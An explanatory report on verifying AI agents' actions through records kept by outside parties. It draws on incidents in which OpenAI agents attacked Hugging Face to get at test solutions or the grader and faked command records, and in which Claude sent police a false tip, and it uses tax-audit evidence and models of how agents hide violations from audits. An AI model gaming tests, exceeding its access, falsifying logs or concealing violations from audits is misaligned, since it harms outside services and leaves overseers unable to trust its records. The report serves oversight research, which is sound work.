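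The main source was a code sandbox, an environment for running programs, that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud company Modal had set it up, and the agents had worked from it. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and correlated them with its own platform logs, including those of the machines that process datasets. The sandbox logs helped identify the commands the agents had run, and the platform logs helped establish what had happened at Hugging Face.

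Hugging Face could therefore check the two sources against each other where they overlapped. This mattered because the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and may have been able to alter its logs. Where the sources did not overlap, Hugging Face had to rely on one of them. It recovered 17,600 actions, but the total may be higher.

Nobody had chosen the sandbox as a place to keep records, and its logs became evidence only because Hugging Face managed to retrieve them during its response. A firm planning its records can't count on being able to retrieve such logs.

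The parties also corrected and completed each other's public accounts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that OpenAI's update on 28 July identified a software product involved that Hugging Face had not named. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had gained access to four accounts at four services. On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its timeline to clarify that the sandbox belonged to a customer and that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised.

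OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, however, so a reader should not treat the companies' reports as two fully independent accounts.

Some apparent differences arise because the companies counted different things. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, but Hugging Face's list begins on 9 July. The dates are compatible because the list covers the agents' activity on the sandbox, which they used as a base for the whole campaign.

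### What only the operator's records could show

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The inference was reasonable, since the agents had accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with such tests. But platform logs can show which files an agent opened without showing why.

OpenAI's transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of these transcripts over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

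OpenAI's report nevertheless describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The operator and the outside investigators both had access to transcripts but emphasised different motives, so the transcripts did not settle why the agents acted as they did.

The operator's records were better for counting the agents. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", although its first disclosure mentioned a swarm of sandboxes. Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts and a record of messages between agents to estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face could not have counted them reliably from its own records, because agents can share a machine or use more than one.

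### What the transcripts lacked

Each transcript had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues developed a way to estimate when the actions occurred.

This gap makes it hard to match the transcripts with an outside record. Suppose Hugging Face's logs contain a request at 02:28. An investigator can rule out agents that were not running then, but has no direct way to find the matching line in a transcript that covers several days. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to compare the request's contents with many long transcripts.

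Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the record of agents' communications and looked for the action that had produced each one. Starting from the messages let them detect actions missing from the transcripts. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. (A random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points at that level.)

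The test could not reveal an agent that took part without using the message board. Both records also came from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the period under investigation and supplied the data. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts. Their result is therefore good evidence about accidental gaps but weaker evidence against deliberate concealment by an operator.

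Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts were also false in places, although all the false passages that Wijk and colleagues found were small.

Few people could have read this much material. Hugging Face analysed its logs with an AI model run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it would normally expect to take days. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Investigators in a similar position should probably have a model from another developer repeat at least part of the work.

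### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

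Anthropic therefore revealed the tip, and the recipient's record confirmed it. The police website had held the tip all along, but nobody there had reason to connect it with an AI company. Anthropic could identify the tip as its model's work but needed the police to establish what happened to it. Together, the two records showed that a false tip had arrived and gone no further.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Anthropic's model sent the tip. Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic did not discover the incident for more than two months. If so, Anthropic notified the police less than three weeks after discovering it.

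Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes several kinds of unintended action on real systems, including cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

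The report does not name the organisations, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the organisations what their records contain. The Philadelphia police issued their own statement, which readers can compare with Anthropic's account. For the unnamed organisations, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account alone.

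### The incidents that nobody has found

An earlier Anthropic investigation shows that an operator can easily overlook an incident in its own files. On 30 July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of relevant ones. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes both searches.

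Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe or worse. The result is more reassuring than that of the first search, because the wider search did not depend on a recipient noticing damage or on staff guessing correctly which tests had internet access. But it could find only what the transcripts contained, and OpenAI's case shows that transcripts can have gaps.

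The incidents that become public are not a representative sample. Suppose agents take 100 unauthorised actions and only 40 leave a record with an outside party. If investigators discover ten actions, all because that party noticed something, outside records will have helped in every known case, but they would be useless for at least 60 of the 100 actions.

The size of an incident probably also affects whether anyone discovers it. The Hugging Face attack involved thousands of actions and set off the company's monitoring. The Philadelphia tip was a single form that looked like spam. If Anthropic had not found it, the police would probably never have learned where it came from, even though they had a copy.

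The known cases support only the claim that outside records help investigators reconstruct events once somebody suspects a problem. The parties compared their records only after the agents had acted, and had to match entries by whatever details the entries shared. Signed receipts with common identifiers would have made matching easier, at least for actions that reached a service willing to issue them. The cases do not show how many problems a routine comparison would have found, because the parties had not set one up beforehand in any of them. They also do not show how many actions neither side recorded, since such an action becomes a known incident only if someone notices its effects.

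## What two-sided reporting has achieved in tax and financial audit

Tax authorities have compared reports from both sides of a transaction for decades. An employer reports the wages it pays, a bank reports interest, and the authority checks both against the tax return. Economists have studied the results among hundreds of thousands of taxpayers, many of whom could have gained money by lying. Nobody has yet measured how AI services behave when each one knows that the other party reports the same transaction. A 2026 IETF draft proposes that every participant in an agent's work generate its own audit records.

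The comparison with AI services is weak in several places. Taxpayers fear fines, and the law requires their employers and banks to report, whereas supplier B has no legal duty to tell anyone about Firm A's orders. Incentives also don't explain why a harness loses entries in a crash. The tax studies are therefore most relevant to an operator that decides what its log will contain, and have little bearing on accidental faults.

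### Denmark: income that somebody else reports

The clearest evidence comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income.

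The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income, especially when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. An audit in the first year had a similar effect. People apparently weighed the risk of getting caught, at least for income that nobody else reported.

Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and the letters, but not which income had a second report. Wages differ from self-employment income in other ways, and so may the people who earn them. But audits can miss cash income that left no trace, so the real difference in evasion between the two kinds of income may be larger than the measured one.

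### Chile: a paper trail that stops at the consumer

Value-added tax (VAT) gives firms a reason to create the second record. A Chilean firm pays 19 percent of the difference between its sales and its purchases. To deduct a purchase, it needs a receipt from the supplier, and that receipt is evidence of the supplier's sale. The buyer wants to overstate the amount and the seller wants to understate it, so they have little to gain from agreeing on a false figure. This incentive is missing at the last sale in the chain, because a consumer cannot deduct the purchase and so has no reason to ask for a receipt.

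Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether this paper trail deters evasion. The Chilean tax authority randomly chose about 102,000 of the study's 445,734 firms and told them by letter that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 firms received no letter. Over the next four months, the letter raised the median VAT payment by 7.6 percent. Two other letters, one about a website's new features and one about the duty to pay taxes, had little or no effect, so the threat of an audit mattered more than hearing from the authority.

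Pomeranz then looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, and compared the parts of their tax returns.

| Item in the return | Who else usually records it | Effect of the letter on the share of firms declaring more than a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | Nobody | Up 1.33 percentage points |
| Sales to other firms | The buyer | Up 0.12 points, too little to distinguish from zero |
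| Purchases | The supplier | Up 0.16 points, too little to distinguish from zero |

An audit is more likely to uncover a false figure if another firm has recorded the true one. If firms had been cheating equally on all three items, the letter should have led them to correct the items with a second record most. They corrected their sales to consumers instead, which suggests that they had already been reporting the other items more honestly. This inference depends on firms not having read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular. Pomeranz found no sign that they did in interviews with firms before the mailing.

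Most Chilean firms at the time kept these records in handwritten books, which the authority could compare only during an audit. The mere possibility of a comparison seems to have deterred many firms from evading tax, but official estimates of VAT evasion in Chile since 1990 still range from 12 to 27 percent.

A second experiment covered firms that the deterrent had failed to stop. The authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms with suspicious returns and told a random half that it would audit them. Delays and an earthquake prevented most of the audits, but inspectors reached 1,527 firms and recorded their trading partners. The share of suppliers paying more VAT than a year earlier rose by about 4.3 percentage points more among the warned firms' suppliers than among the other firms' suppliers. The warned firms' customers showed no significant change.

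Pomeranz could not observe hidden sales directly, but this pattern suggests that some firms and their suppliers had been colluding to keep sales out of both sets of books, and that threatening one party with an audit was enough to end the arrangement. A firm that expects an audit wants its purchases recorded so that it can deduct them, and the supplier then has to declare the sales. If the trading partners had instead been submitting conflicting figures and hoping that nobody would compare them, the warning should have raised payments by customers as well.

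A and B may be under less pressure to tell the truth than two Chilean firms are. Buyer and seller have opposing interests in the VAT figures that the authority wants to check. B wants to be paid for 4,000 units, so it has a reason to insist on the right quantity when dealing with A. But B has no reason to care about A's 800-unit limit, and it profits when A orders more than that. B might therefore agree to give A's auditor a smaller figure than the one on its bill. Before relying on a counterparty's record, an auditor should ask what that party would lose by helping to hide the action.

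### Ecuador: correct revenue, higher costs

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than other sources showed, asking them to correct their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. The sources were customers' lists of their purchases from the firms, and data from credit card companies, customs and banks. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the firms responded.

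Finding a discrepancy achieves little if nobody has to answer for it. In Ecuador, only 11 to 19 percent of firms notified of a discrepancy filed a correction, depending on the tax year. Some notices never arrived, and the tax authority could legally prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated how much revenue the authority had found, but those for 2008 did not. When firms knew that figure, those that did raise their declared revenue followed it closely.

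| Notice | Corrected returns that matched the authority's figure exactly | Average increase per dollar of missing revenue, among firms that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the figure (2009 and 2010) | 36 percent | 93 cents |
| Did not state it (2008) | 6 percent | 36 cents |

The authority's figure was usually lower than a firm's true revenue, because its sources did not cover cash sales to consumers, for example. A firm that matched the figure exactly was probably still leaving something out, and had learned how much it could safely omit. The notices that stated the figure may therefore have had less of an advantage over the others than first appeared. An auditor should ask A for a complete account of its orders before telling A what B has reported. Otherwise A can correct order 4, which it knows B has disclosed, and still leave out an order it placed with another supplier.

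The firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profits hardly changed. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the corrections would have brought in about $23 million if declared costs had stayed the same. The notices brought in about $2 million.

Forgetfulness probably doesn't explain these returns, since more than half the notices concerned over $50,000 of missing revenue and 28 percent of the firms had originally declared no revenue at all. The firms also tended to raise costs that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Some of the added costs may have been genuine, because firms sometimes understate both revenue and costs to look small. Among Ecuadorian firms more broadly, 26 percent of returns declared lower costs than other parties had reported. But the authority could not tell which added costs were genuine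 without expensive audits, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Ecuadorian firms were not typical, because the authority had chosen them for their discrepancies. But the Danish and Chilean results show the same pattern. People cheat less on whatever a second party also records, and misreporting persists in, or moves to, the rest.

Suppose Firm A logs a false quantity for an order, and the auditor produces Firm B's record showing 4,000 units. A corrects its entry but adds that a manager had approved an exception to the limit. If only A records approvals, this new claim is harder to check than the quantity was. B's record is enough to test the quantity, but to test whether A followed its policy, the auditor also needs outside evidence of approvals, cancellations and anything else that could excuse the order.

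### Firms that exist to issue false invoices

Matching records don't prove that a sale took place if the seller is a sham. Some firms sell invoices for goods that they never deliver. At Chile's 19% rate, a false invoice for 1,000,000 pesos before tax reduces the buyer's VAT bill by 190,000. If the buyer pays 60,000 for the invoice, it gains 130,000. The seller owes the authority 190,000 on the supposed sale, but it can close down before anyone collects, or offset the sale with false purchase invoices of its own. In the second case, both firms declare the transaction, so comparing their records reveals no mismatch.

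According to Pomeranz, Chile's tax authority required firms to use receipts that it had approved and stamped in advance. It also numbered the receipts, so a firm had to explain any missing sales receipts at an audit. These rules made it harder to print receipts in the name of a firm that did not exist, but they could not prevent a registered firm from writing a false sale on a genuine receipt.

A digital signature has the same weakness. Firm A can create a pair of keys in seconds, call one of them "B's key" and sign any number of receipts that will pass every mathematical check. The auditor should obtain B's public key from B itself, or from a register that A cannot edit, and check every signature against it. AI agents do not automatically take either step. During the July attack on Hugging Face, nineteen of OpenAI's agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages in one day after an agent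 had accidentally posted under another's name. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found one agent acting on a signature it had never checked.

B needs to verify A's agent as well. An article in Fortune (2026) on purchases by AI agents argues that a retailer needs a verifiable link between the customer's account, the particular agent and the task the customer approved, and cannot rely on the name of the company that provides the agent. Without that link, B may have a genuine signature from a large AI company and still not know whose order it has accepted.

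A verified key shows who signed, but not whether the signer is independent. If A's owners also own B, the same people can decide what both logs contain. An auditor should look up who owns and controls B, whether B has other customers, and whether it has the staff and premises to do the work it invoices for. For an AI service, the equivalent questions are who runs its servers and who can change its software. Two services with different names may share an administrator who can edit both records.

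### Parmalat, Wirecard and control of the request

Auditors check a company's cash by asking its bank. Two large frauds defeated this check, which should be among the most reliable in auditing.

The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in December 2003. Bonlat, its subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, claimed to have about €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America, and Bonlat's auditor had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. The bank then announced that the account did not exist and that the letter was a forgery. According to press reports at the time, the auditor had sent its request to confirm the balance through Parmalat's own mail. Parmalat's staff could therefore intercept the request and forge a reply.

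Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines probably did not exist. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents bearing their names were false. The Financial Times reported that, for several earlier years, the auditor EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to keep there. EY had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the money.

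Like its US counterpart, the international standard on confirmations, ISA 505, requires the auditor to control both the request and the reply. That control includes choosing whom to ask and checking the address. An auditor who doubts that a reply is reliable must look for further evidence.

For A and B, this means the auditor should query B's service at an address it has verified independently, without going through A's gateway or using a link that A supplies. The auditor can include a fresh random number in the query and require B to sign that number together with its answer, which prevents A from passing off an old answer as a new one. If A's harness has to forward the exchange, B should also encrypt the answer so that only the auditor can read it.

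Contacting the bank directly would probably have exposed the Parmalat letter, but it does not protect against a dishonest employee at the bank. In the Wirecard case, one of the Philippine banks blamed an employee for a false document. If one administrator at B can sign anything with B's key, A needs to bribe only that person. The auditor can reduce this risk by requesting B's complete log and its earlier checkpoints, which would be harder for one employee to fake than a single letter.

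### More frequent audits and better concealment

In the tax studies, a higher risk of an audit made people report more honestly. It may also lead those who continue to cheat to hide it better. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model of AI agents to show that stronger auditing deters some violations and makes the remaining ones better hidden.

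A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 100 points. An audit always detects an open violation but detects a hidden one only 20 percent of the time. Hiding a violation takes the agent 5 points of effort.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost of acting openly | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper option | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
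| 5 percent | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Acting openly | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Hiding | 2 percent |

An agent that would gain 6 points from a violation commits it at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one. An agent that would gain 20 points commits it at either rate, but starts to hide it when audits become more frequent. At the higher rate, the auditor does twice as many audits but catches a smaller share of the violations. A fall in detected violations could therefore mean better behaviour, better concealment or both. Another theoretical paper, *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), likewise finds that a penalty above a threshold makes concealed cheating more advantageous than open cheating.

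Larger penalties can in principle make up for rare audits. Penalties for people are limited, because nobody can pay a fine greater than their wealth and few would accept a job that carried such a risk. Gans and Holden point out that an AI agent's provider writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. If audits examine one action in 1,000 and detect 20 percent of hidden violations, a penalty of 100,000 points is enough to deter an agent that would gain 20 points from a violation.

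This works only if some evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which actions the auditor will check. If the agent can hide all the evidence, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty can deter violations. The provider then has to reduce what the agent gains from a violation (for example, by giving it credit for stopping), make concealment harder, or remove some of the ways to do it. A record that the agent cannot reach helps meet the first condition, and drawing the sample only after a checkpoint helps meet the second.

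Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers to their test by unauthorised means. The published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had got the answers, so they kept attacking systems to find ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some agents also developed ways to make a record of their commands show actions they had not taken. The case shows that agents may falsify records when they expect oversight, but a single case cannot show how concealment changes as audits become more frequent.

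Nordqvist (2026) stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. The prediction assumes an agent that understands the audit and scoring rules and weighs a violation against the expected penalty. A real model may not have learned the objective its provider wrote, and may ignore a penalty it has rarely or never received in training.

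The argument for very large penalties also applies only to a provider disciplining its own agent. If Firm A's managers programmed the harness to omit orders above 800 units, the auditor is again dealing with a company. Firm A can lose no more than it owns, and a penalty in the agent's training objective does not affect the managers.
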